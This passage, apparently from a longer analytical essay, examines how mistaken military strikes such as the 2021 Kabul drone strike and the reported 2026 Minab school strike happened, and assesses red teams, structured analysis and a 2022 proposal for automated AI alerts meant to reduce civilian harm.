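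Finally, the aid would have to list the evidence that nobody had looked for. In Kabul, the list might have included the licence plate, the driver's name and the owner of the building where the car spent so much time. In the invented example, suppose an analyst looks up the address and finds an aid group's office, a result ten times more likely if the driver is harmless. Even if the cell had wrongly reached 71%, the odds would drop from 243:99 to 243:990, a chance of about 20%.

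A computer can easily look up an address that is in its database. Hartig complains that, after twenty years in Kabul, the military either had no full list of such places or had not entered one into a system that would protect them. Better software would not have fixed either problem.

Spotting the children is a separate task that depends on the camera. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies notes Said's finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. The Center for Naval Analyses argued in 2022 that automated alerts could have helped in Kabul, but the system would have had to detect the children through trees, on poor video, with perhaps two minutes left before the strike.

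### A person whose job is to disagree

Said's remedy was to have a person in the strike cell challenge each inference, a role the military calls a red team. He imagined this person telling the others that the activity they were seeing might be hostile but "could also be very benign", according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*.

A dissenter would have been worth trying at 11:19 a.m., when the men unloaded the jugs. The dissenter could have asked whose building it was and had more than five hours to get an answer. At 4:51 p.m. the same question would have been nearly useless. A dissenter needs to object early and, as the "possible COMAIR" call on the Vincennes suggests, propose something the cell can check.

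The dissenter also needs information that the cell lacks. Donahue was senior, experienced and outside the cell, but his questions did not uncover the mistake. The published accounts don't say what he asked. If the answers came from the cell, he would have heard about explosives and a safe house in an account that already assumed the doubtful first step was correct. Someone who sits with the cell all day might adopt its view for the same reason. Software has the advantage that it doesn't get tired or embarrassed, but it would be no more independent than Donahue if it read only the cell's log.

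Assigning someone to argue the other side may not be enough. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports experimental evidence that people who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people who were assigned to disagree.

The investigators disagreed about how much anyone could have done to prevent the errors. Central Command's inquiry called them "unavoidable given the circumstances", while Said described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Said's view fits the record better, given how long the aid group's office was under observation. But he limited his recommendations to quick strikes in self-defence. Hartig thought this too narrow, since the military uses the same analysts and methods for other strikes, and wondered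 why it didn't already have red teams for this.

### The 2022 Action Plan

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a wider reform in January 2022, five months after the strike. That July, InterAction (2022), an alliance of aid organisations, urged the Pentagon to address misidentification and confirmation bias in the plan it was writing. The Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) in August, setting eleven objectives. CIVIC (2024), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, later called it an unprecedented commitment.

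Objective 5, on misidentification, required the regional and specialist commands to set up red teams and to train people about cognitive bias before they deploy. Each command also had to publish a policy on positive identification, stating which sources count and how certain staff must be of both a target's location and its identity. The Joint Staff was to standardise the words officers use for degrees of certainty. In Kabul, such a policy might have required somebody to record separately that the car was certainly in the courtyard and that its link to Islamic State was inferred.

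Other objectives of the plan are also relevant to the Kabul strike. The plan created teams to study civilian life around possible targets and ordered that the locations of humanitarian organisations be added to intelligence databases, which might have alerted the analysts to the aid group's office. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 staff at first, to collect lessons and support commanders. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that, after a strike, commands were to start by assuming that an allegation of civilian harm was more likely than not to be accurate.

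The Pentagon initially asked for two red-team members at each of eight commands. It expected eventually to need four at each, plus four at every subordinate command that directs strikes. Two people can review plans made days ahead, but they can't keep a 24-hour watch on every car that a drone follows. Later cuts to civilian-protection staff worsened the shortage.

The plan offers no evidence that its remedies work. The commands were to begin bias training in the 2023 financial year, but a review of how to improve such training was not scheduled until 2025.

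### Do structured techniques reduce the bias?

The plan also recommends structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for working through evidence. In the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

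For Ahmadi's car, the table might have had columns for "attacker" and "man at work". The bags, the passengers and the winding route fit both, so analysts following the method would have given them little weight. The method would have helped less with double counting, because each clue gets its own row and analysts have to notice for themselves when several rows depend on the same misreading.

Experiments give the method limited support. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave people a large body of evidence about an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa and had some of them use the method. Although it is meant for professionals, it reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

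Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent and more prone to error. These analysts were working on a written problem at a desk, so a strike cell following a moving car would probably skip more steps.

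Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not. It worked better to adjust each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% and then average them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A computer can do both steps instantly. But averaging works best when people make different mistakes, and in the Kabul case the analysts seem to have made the same one.

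## A 2022 research proposal for four automated alerts

In February 2022, six months after the Kabul strike, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposed four automated alerts for strike cells. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski both worked at CNA, the organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses. Lewis had been studying how American forces kill civilians by accident since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Ilachinski writes on military AI. They present no prototype or test results of their own. They base the proposal on past incidents, reasoning that anyone who knows how the mistakes happen can identify the ones that software might detect.

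### Where the incidents came from

CNA's method grew out of research on friendly fire. After American fire caused a significant share of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, CNA analysts began reconstructing such accidents from military exercises and looking for common causes. In 2003 they did the same for real cases in Iraq, using investigation reports, data from combat systems and press coverage.

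One of those cases also hurt civilians. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the same case, a strike by an F-14. A ground controller told the pilot that the enemy was at a T-shaped junction. It was a crossroads, but the controller could see only three of its four arms. The pilot found soldiers at a T-shaped junction, got the controller's approval and attacked. The soldiers were American special forces with Kurdish allies, and civilians were with them. Nineteen Kurdish fighters and civilians died.

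Records of civilian casualties came later. In Iraq the military began tracking them in 2004, mainly because troops were shooting drivers at checkpoints and from convoys. In Afghanistan the coalition began recording every kind of incident in late 2008. Its commander wanted to disprove allegations he believed were false, but many turned out to be true. The coalition kept a spreadsheet listing each incident's date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. From 2009 CNA's analysts combined it with operational records and, where available, information from the press and civil society. Later studies added incidents from Syria, Somalia and the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen, which brought the total to about 2,000 incidents.

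Lewis and Ilachinski's main finding is that in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan in which civilians died, the target itself was civilian. Commanders there had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. CNA (2018) had already reported the same fraction for casualties rather than incidents. One of its examples is a farmer in a ditch whom a sniper mistook for a fighter after a gun battle.

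There is some evidence that the analysis helped. After commanders changed their orders in response to it, civilian casualties fell by 20 percent within a year, and casualties per operation also fell where analysts could measure them. Other things in the war were changing too, so the analysis may not account for the whole drop. Studying many incidents at once also guarded against overreacting to a few. For example, troops had stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because some of the shots had hit civilians. CNA found that stopping had made matters worse on balance, because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn a driver.

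The sample is good evidence that certain mistakes recur, but weaker evidence of how common each one is. A strike that kills a family by mistake looks like a success until somebody shows who the dead were, so official records probably miss misidentification more often than other errors. Lewis and colleagues report that officers from the campaign against Islamic State all insisted, during a 2018 review, that they always knew when a strike had harmed civilians, but the data contradicted them.

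The "half" figure also doesn't apply easily to other wars, although the 2024 report uses it for military operations generally. In Iraq and Syria, the share was 4 or 17 percent, depending on which incidents one counts. The 2022 report also doesn't give the split between misperception and misassociation within the Afghan half, and that split matters a great deal for judging the alerts.

The sample can show that people sometimes confuse two vehicles before a mistaken strike. But a checking aid also needs an estimate of false alarms, or how often the software would flag a swap when the crew had been following the right vehicle all along. The sample can't provide that estimate because it contains only strikes that went wrong, not the thousands that went right.

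### Twelve pathways

Lewis and Ilachinski arranged the causes as a tree with two main branches, misidentification and collateral damage. Misidentification divides into misperception and misassociation. Planners expected and accepted some collateral damage, but in most of the collateral damage cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the harm was unexpected, either because civilians went unnoticed or because the weapon had unforeseen effects.

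A 2023 follow-up, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, counted twelve pathways at the ends of the tree's branches, and Lewis and colleagues described them in detail the next year. Hathaway and Khan used US military assessments to sort American mistakes into similar groups, so the tree does not depend only on CNA's judgement. The right-hand column below shows which of the four alerts could plausibly catch each error.

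| Type | Pathway | Alert that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Civilians behave as a threat might | None |
| Misperception | Civilians or their property look like a threat | Protected symbols, on marked sites |
| Misperception | Another sign seems to match, such as a phone signal or an informant's report | None |
| Misassociation | True information about a threat gets attached to the wrong target | Swapped vehicle; sometimes protected symbols |
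| Collateral damage | Planners expect the harm and accept it | None |
| Collateral damage | Planners overlook civilians already there | People near the target, if they come into view |
| Collateral damage | Civilians arrive after the planners' check | Changes since the estimate |
| Collateral damage | The cell overlooks civilians in an unplanned strike | People near the target |
| Collateral damage | Civilians move in at about the time of the strike | People near the target |
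| Collateral damage | The weapon misses | None |
| Collateral damage | The weapon does more damage than expected | None |
| Collateral damage | The target explodes and spreads the damage | None |

The four alerts do not address half of the twelve pathways. The follow-up's statement that AI could at least partly address all twelve is based on a wider set of tools, including better damage estimates and software for choosing weapons. The alerts' largest gap is misperception, where a civilian does something innocent and the cell interprets it as hostile. The white bags at the Syrian cotton gin would probably not have triggered any of the alerts.

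### People entering the target area

The first alert would tell the crew when somebody new had appeared near the target. It would run object recognition on live video and compare what is around the target now with what was there earlier. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017, already used similar software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage.

Lewis and Ilachinski rank late arrivals among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations. One reason is that drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they don't see somebody walking in from the side until it is too late. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. If the software analyzed only the zoomed picture, it would miss the same people, so it would need a wide view or a second camera.

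It would also have to monitor a wide area around the target. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a child running at three metres per second can cover 60 metres before it hits. Once the crew has fired, an alert helps only if they can steer the weapon away. American crews had a tactic called Shift Cold, in which they chose an empty spot beforehand and redirected the bomb there if civilians appeared. Lewis and colleagues note that it worked only with laser-guided bombs, because the Pentagon had not sought the capability for other kinds.

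The alert would fail whenever the camera could not see people. In Afghanistan, women and children made up a larger share of the casualties when aircraft hit buildings, because they were more likely to be indoors and unobserved. On a busy street, the alert might go off continually.

The flag would also count people without identifying them. If a cell already believes that a driver is a bomber, it may mistake two more men beside the car for accomplices, as the analysts in Kabul did with Ahmadi's colleagues. The flag could then strengthen the case for firing, even though it is meant to protect bystanders.

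### Changes since the collateral damage estimate

A collateral damage estimate describes a place at one moment, but the strike may come weeks later. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process for checking whether the place had changed since the estimate. Their second alert would compare the images behind the estimate with newer ones taken for the strike and flag differences, such as three more cars outside the building. The cell could then redo the estimate or keep watching.

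Small signs like this matter because the estimates use a standard statistical model of where people are, and war disrupts their routines. Planners may assume everyone has fled an area of heavy fighting, but in some confirmed incidents, families were hiding there. Militaries do not correct the models with the results of real strikes, so the same error can recur.

The aid compares later images with a first set, so if a family was already in the building when the first set was taken, both sets may look alike and the aid will give no warning. A family that arrives on foot and shelters in the basement may leave nothing visible from above. Shadows, seasons and camera angles can also make two pictures differ when nobody has moved in, and in a town under bombardment almost everything changes. For an unplanned strike, there may be no earlier picture.

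This alert is meant to detect new people around a target, though it might sometimes reveal that the target itself has changed. One of the report's diagrams includes a warehouse that has become a religious centre. New images would reveal this change only if the building, or the activity around it, looked different from outside.

### A tracked vehicle swapped for another

The third alert addresses misidentification most directly. Software would store the appearance of the vehicle the cell first identified and keep comparing it with the vehicle on the screen. If the two no longer matched, the software would warn that the camera might have switched to a different vehicle. In the example of the baker's blue van, the roof rack would trigger this alert.

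Lewis and Ilachinski think swaps go unnoticed because nobody rechecks the target's identity once tracking has begun. They also suggest checking whether the target still has the same "intelligence signature", for example whether the phone that first drew attention to the van is still travelling with it. This could help when two vehicles look alike.

Poor video, a new viewing angle or a common model of car would weaken the visual comparison. The alert might mistake a van for a different one after it passes through shade, or miss a switch between two white Corollas. It would also miss every case in which the cell was tracking the wrong vehicle from the start. It would correctly indicate that the vehicle had not changed, and an officer might take that as support for the original identification.

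Misassociation can also happen when one person hands a target over to another. In October 2015, American ground forces in Kunduz, Afghanistan, asked an AC-130 gunship to attack a building, gave the crew its coordinates and described it as "T-shaped". The coordinates led to an open field. The crew found a T-shaped building 400 metres away, and after some discussion the controller cleared them to attack it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the intended target was a prison that the Taliban were besieging. The building the crew attacked was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and 42 people were killed.

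Software that compares vehicles would not have helped in Kunduz. A much simpler program could have compared the coordinates in the request with the crew's aim point and warned that they were 400 metres apart. But the crew already knew about the gap and had resolved it by relying on the building's shape. To help, the warning would also have had to reach the ground controller and prompt the controller and crew to compare something other than the shape.

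### Protected symbols

The fourth alert would search the video for markings on buildings, compare them with a library of protected emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, and warn the crew or their commanders. The hospital in Kunduz, for example, had flags on its roof and a logo visible from the air. Lewis and Ilachinski consider this alert the most straightforward of their proposals, and Australian forces had already tried it in field experiments.

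People miss emblems because they are concentrating on a suspected threat or because infrared cameras do not show colour clearly. CNA's follow-up warns that the second problem has grown as armed forces rely more on infrared sensors. But software reading the same infrared picture would also lack the colour, so it would have to recognise the emblem by its shape or use an ordinary camera, which is of little use at night unless the emblem is lit.

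A library of only the treaty emblems would leave out the logos of aid groups, including the one in Kunduz. Wear or damage can make a symbol unreadable, and many clinics and schools have none. An enemy may paint a red cross on an arms store, or a real hospital may have lost its legal protection, so the crew cannot tell from the alert alone whether an attack would be lawful. The alert gives them a reason to stop and find out what the building is.

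### A record of civilian life

For most misperceptions, Lewis and Ilachinski offer a separate proposal, a civilian pattern of life. Armed forces already build patterns of life, but mainly by noting visits to places they associate with the enemy. They count a man's visit to a suspected safe house against him, but don't record that he spent the rest of the day at a charity.

A civilian record would begin with a map of what places are for, then add when and how people normally use them. As the cell followed a vehicle, software would compare the vehicle's stops and movements with the record. It might report that the baker's van had visited a flour merchant and four shops at hours when bakers usually make deliveries. This wouldn't prove the driver innocent, because militants buy bread too, but it would give the cell a specific peaceful explanation that an analyst could check.

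Such a record can also change what it takes to identify something as hostile. Lewis and colleagues explain that if a military network lists an object as unknown, a report that it is hostile only adds information, but if the network already lists it as civilian, the same report creates a conflict that somebody has to resolve. Merely having an entry for a house or an office could force a second check.

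Lewis and colleagues suggest gathering the data from city maps, online sources, aid organisations, local leaders, academic specialists and the military's own patrols. Some of it would be hard to get from the air. In one of their cases, soldiers saw people on a mountain near their base, and the commander reasoned that no good people would be there. The soldiers killed five teenage girls who were gathering hay for their animals. A record of where the villagers cut hay could have prevented that mistake, if somebody had asked them and passed the answer on to the base.

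Getting information to the forces that need it has been a persistent problem. Médecins Sans Frontières sent the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital to American and Afghan forces three days before the attack. The coordinates were on the no-strike list at headquarters, but neither the gunship nor the troops on the ground had access to the list. The list also could not include moving entries such as aid convoys. In 2023 CNA described a remedy that the US Agency for International Development was developing, the Human Security Information System. Aid groups would report their sites in a standard format, and military data links could carry the reports to the forces making decisions.

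A civilian record goes out of date as people flee and buildings change use, so an old one could mislead a cell in either direction. Aid groups may hesitate to contribute if either side might treat them as informants. A force could also use the record to nominate targets by looking for people who depart from the normal pattern. Lewis and Ilachinski don't discuss that use, but nothing in the data would prevent it.

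The researchers drew up a grid matching 26 protective measures with 33 kinds of AI application. They judged 19 of the 33 relevant to a civilian pattern of life, more than for any other measure, and present this as a sign of promise. It also suggests that the record would be hard to build, because it would depend on many technologies working together, whereas recognising a red cross needs one or two. The entries in the grid are, as the researchers acknowledge, their own judgements and not test results.

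### An automated pause

Because a crew can carry on with an attack after a flag appears, Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software might also pause an engagement when it finds certain risks or when the cell has not met certain requirements. They base the idea on "tactical patience", a practice from Afghanistan in which forces took extra time to confirm what they were seeing if the situation allowed. In their example, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children.

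A pause would require someone to make a deliberate decision to continue. The proposal does not specify the important details, such as how long the pause would last, who could end it and whether it would apply after a weapon had left the aircraft. Troops under fire would need a way to bypass the pause, and the proposal acknowledges that some situations call for immediate force.

An exception for emergencies would need limits. CNA found that strikes in Afghanistan sometimes began in self-defence and continued after the danger had ended. Lewis and colleagues add that ground forces sometimes reported an "imminent threat" when they meant an attack in the next day or two, and aircrews took this to mean they had to fire at once. During a pause, a controller could be asked whether anyone was under attack at that moment, a question they can answer in seconds.

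### Would it have worked in Kabul?

Lewis and Ilachinski think their tools might have helped in Kabul. An alert about people near the car, perhaps combined with an automatic pause, might have given the decision-makers more time to look. They also think a civilian pattern of life might have cast doubt on whether the car was a threat.

The alert would have had only about two minutes to detect the children through the trees. Software that examined every frame might have detected them in that time, and the cell could probably have waited safely, since the latest intelligence pointed to an attack the next day.

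If the alert had worked and the cell had held its fire, the children might have lived. But the alert concerns bystanders, and Ahmadi was the target, so the cell would still have believed that he was a bomber. It could have struck him later on an empty stretch of road and recorded the strike as a success.

The other three alerts would probably not have helped him. The drones seem to have followed the same car all day, so a swap detector would have had nothing to detect. His car was linked to the warning about a white Corolla before the tracking began. The strike was unplanned, so there may have been no earlier estimate of the courtyard to compare, and the published accounts mention no protected emblem on the car or at the house.

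The civilian record is the strongest counterfactual because it could have cast doubt on the identification hours earlier. Lewis and colleagues report that two of the car's stops were connected with Ahmadi's employer, and that the US Agency for International Development knew both places because it sponsored them. Nobody involved in the targeting decision had this information. The car had also stopped at a Taliban-controlled police station, an odd place for a member of Islamic State, since the two groups were enemies.

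Even so, the cell might have explained the office away, because it already thought the unloading there was a militant's delivery. A note that the building belonged to an American-funded aid group would have made that much harder to believe, especially if the note arrived early enough for someone to phone the group. The record might well have saved Ahmadi if somebody had entered the office in it.

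This is still one case, and the tools were chosen with broad knowledge of what had gone wrong. A fairer test would run the alerts on recordings of many strikes, including correct ones, with the outcomes withheld from both the software and the people reading its warnings. It would show how many mistakes the alerts caught and how often they would have interrupted attacks on real targets.

### Caveats and later work

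Lewis and Ilachinski call their report a first step and say that no technology will remove the risk to civilians. They chose narrow tasks because they thought AI suited only well-defined problems, and they left open-ended ones, such as finding another way to achieve a mission, to people. General-purpose AI models can now suggest such alternatives, so that boundary is less firm than it was in early 2022. Lewis and Ilachinski were also unsure that armed forces would want the tools. They saw no military seeking equipment mainly to protect civilians, and pointed out that forces had bought even precision weapons to hit targets more effectively.

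The legal scholar Margulies cites the report to support the point that AI could give planners more information about civilian patterns of life. Dorsey objects to relying on human oversight to correct software, and that objection also applies to checking aids.

Lewis's later work focuses more on what happens after somebody notices a problem. Lewis and colleagues find that civilian harm usually follows several failures at once, and that often somebody knew a fact that would have stopped the attack. In February 2010, American troops in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, intercepted a message suggesting that fighters were gathering, but could not tell where it came from. A drone crew linked it to three vehicles nearby. An analyst watching the video saw at least one child and told the drone crew, but the ground commander was never told. The commander also did not know that the vehicles, which the crew had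 described as "flanking" the troops, were driving away. Helicopters attacked, killing 27 civilians. An automatic alert about the child would have had to reach the commander to be useful, because the analyst had already seen the child.

That will be harder in a war against a major power, which would probably jam communications. Lewis and colleagues suggest that units cut off from distant analysts could use local software to detect people moving in their video and to check navigation. They acknowledge that their incidents come mostly from wars against insurgents. Friendly-fire cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and from high-intensity exercises show similar failures, which is some reason to think the same causes would apply in a major war. They want the Pentagon to test this in exercises with recording instruments, as it did for a decade after 1991 to reduce friendly fire.

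The institutions that might run such tests have weakened. In *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025) report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was apparently dismantled under the Trump administration. They also report that earlier, in the campaign against Islamic State, the coalition kept counting civilian casualties as the rate rose but did not change its operations in response.

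## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the reported warnings about old intelligence

Before the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, there was reportedly a software warning of a possible mistake, which the crew of the Vincennes and the strike cell in Kabul did not have. The strike, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American files had listed the site as military for over ten years. Unnamed officials have told reporters that the target database carried notices that its records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved the targets anyway.

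Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the most detailed account of the morning. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian military force that reports to the supreme leader. When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, the staff began phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. One father left with his son about ten minutes before the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound and brought down the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

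Casualty figures differ by source. The best supported count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, because it is based on names. The Associated Press reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN mission also counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsrooms give two versions of the Iranian state media's figure, 168 dead or 168 children plus 14 adults. The first fits the Airwars range. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students.

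The United States almost certainly fired the missile that hit the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had found the United States responsible for hitting it with a Tomahawk cruise missile. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

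An Air Force general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, led the Pentagon's formal inquiry. Central Command has had the report since April, according to an article by the journalist Katrina Manson, published in translation by InoSMI as *Обо всем знали* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. That month, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. Within a month of the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details.

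After a notable strike, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency normally review all the available imagery and intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites three unnamed sources who said nobody had ordered this routine review by early July. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Public knowledge of the causes therefore depends on unnamed officials who spoke to a few newsrooms, chiefly CNN, Bloomberg, the Associated Press and the New York Times. Many other articles repeat those accounts without adding new sources.

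### From naval base to school

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two sharing a compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to a CNN report cited in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026). The Washington Post found walls by 2015, according to Newser's summary, and a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive found that the building was cut off from the base by September 2016. The signs of a playground and football pitch in the table come from Bloomberg's reporting, as retold by Erfan (2026) in the partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

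| Date | On the ground | In American files |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is inside the naval compound | A military site |
| 2015–2016 | Walls and a separate entrance divide it from the base | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst records the change in a separate tool, but the official record stays the same |
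| December 2025 | Dozens of children play in the yard | No change |
| 28 February 2026 | A school day | An approved target |

Accounts differ on what the official record contained. CNN's sources described an entry for a Revolutionary Guard naval base, while the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, possibly because it was confused with a nearby arms depot. Both versions are close to misassociation. In the first, an outdated description stayed with a building whose use had changed, and in the second, one building's description was applied to another.

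People briefed on the early findings told the New York Times that Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated information. If so, the missile probably hit the coordinates the planners had chosen. Some accounts instead treat the neighbouring base as the intended target, which would leave open the possibility that the school was collateral damage.

Specialists choose possible targets years ahead, and nobody may look at them again until a strike is expected, a former senior defence official said in a Guardian article that Reader Supported News reposted as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Before the attack on Iran, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish them all. According to Harici, they started with moving targets that commanders expected to hit first and places that posed an immediate threat to American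 forces. Fixed sites had a lower priority, so analysts did not update the Minab record. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list, and the Minab site was approved.

### The analyst's note

In 2019, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed that the supposed naval facility in Minab had become a school, and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Manson's sources said that at least two of the databases in which analysts comment on images had never been linked to MIDB.

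The correct information was on file seven years before the strike but, like the hospital's coordinates in Kunduz, did not reach the people who needed it. A program with access to both databases could have matched the locations and flagged that one entry described a naval facility and the other a school. This would have required little artificial intelligence, but somebody would have had to connect the databases first. A program that checked only the official record would not have found the conflict.

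Flawed reviews of the site may have contributed to the mistake, along with problems delivering the warnings. Manson reported that analysts reviewed the site several times after 2019 without correcting the record. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Kaine, describes the school as having been repeatedly "revalidated" as a military target. Manson also cites a New York Times report that the targeting staff were using images seven years old. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. If the date is right, the reviewers had images showing a school and still approved it as a base. They may have checked only that the building was still standing, but nobody has published what the reviews involved.

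A written note would have been harder to miss than a few painted lines in a satellite image. The Times also reported that the analyst had told one other person. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that word of the discovery had not spread widely enough among the agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

### The bypassed warnings

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had been warned before the war that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, and Harici adds that both MIDB and MARS indicated when a record needed updating. CNN had three unnamed sources for the warnings, two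 of whom said that commanders had bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation.

If these accounts are right, the warning reached people with the authority to stop the strike while there was still time, but they did not act on it. The warning contained much less information than the analyst's note, however. Commanders could learn from it that the target's record was old, as were the records of other targets in Iran, but not that this target was a school.

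An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that 500 records on a list of 1,000 carry an age warning, and that civilians have taken over 5 of those 500 sites. A commander who drops all 500 spares the 5 civilian sites but gives up 495 real targets. A commander who ignores the warnings hits all 500, including the civilian sites, but supplies the targets that superiors want. The commander could instead have someone compare each old record with a recent photograph. At half an hour per site, this would take 250 hours of work, or ten hours for 25 analysts.

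Twenty-five analysts might not have been available. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Full updates are also slow. Manson reports that when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand old targets there. Nobody could have done the same for Iran in a few days, but a quick check for signs of civilian use is a much smaller job. At Minab, those signs were a wall, a football pitch and, in the December picture, dozens of children.

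The commanders could also have postponed strikes on the doubtful fixed sites, since a building will still be there the next day. Waiting would have had some military disadvantage, because the people and equipment at a naval base may scatter once a war begins. But this building held no naval equipment.

The intelligence agencies already offered optional target vetting. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ever asked for this vetting. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step before the first day of a new campaign. Shanahan saw no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

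If CNN's sources are right, the case is good evidence that commanders can receive a warning in time and still not act on it. The commanders had little to lose by bypassing the notices, while acting on them meant delay and fewer targets. It is unclear from the reports whether they dismissed the warnings one by one or all at once. The automatic pause that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022 might have forced a separate decision about each site. But if the same commanders could have ended the pause, they would have had the same reasons to end it quickly.

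A more specific warning would probably have been harder to dismiss. An officer who read "Record over ten years old" could easily assume that little had changed. A notice that the building now had a playground and its own gate would have identified the mistake, and an analyst could have confirmed those changes from one picture.

One strike cannot show how often commanders bypass such warnings. Measuring that would require counting every warning in the campaign, including those that commanders acted on and those about genuine targets, as researchers have done in other professions. Heeding the warning also might not have saved the school, because re-vetting would have meant another review, and several earlier reviews had left the record unchanged.

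The warnings could still matter legally. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to proceed on such old intelligence "inexcusable". If recklessness is the test, the warnings would help to show that commanders knew the intelligence was old. It would be harder to prove from the warnings alone that anyone consciously accepted a serious risk of hitting civilians.

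### An image comparison on request

The third chance to catch the mistake is unconfirmed and the least well documented, so it deserves less weight than the other two. Computer vision software, which analyses images automatically, could reportedly have compared older and newer satellite images of the site, but only if a reviewer requested it.

If this is true, the images contained the information, but nobody had turned it into a finding that could be delivered or acted on. A check that runs only on request is weak because a reviewer has to doubt the record of a site before asking for the comparison. Someone who already wondered whether the naval base had changed could have looked at a recent picture, so the people who most needed the software were those who had no doubts about the record.

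Running the comparison automatically on every site would solve that problem, but most places change in some way over ten years. A program that reported every new roof and car park would produce long lists that officers would have little time to read before a war. It would have to pick out changes that suggest civilian use, such as a wall between a building and the rest of a base, a separate street entrance or markings for children's games. Public sources could narrow the list further. Reuters reports that the school had its own website, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against services like Google Maps.

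According to Erfan's retelling of Bloomberg's findings, some of Central Command's staff expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. They seem to have been counting on a check that nobody had run. Treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well is called reliance. It is reasonable only if the aid really performs the check and its users know which errors it can find.

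### Disputed causes

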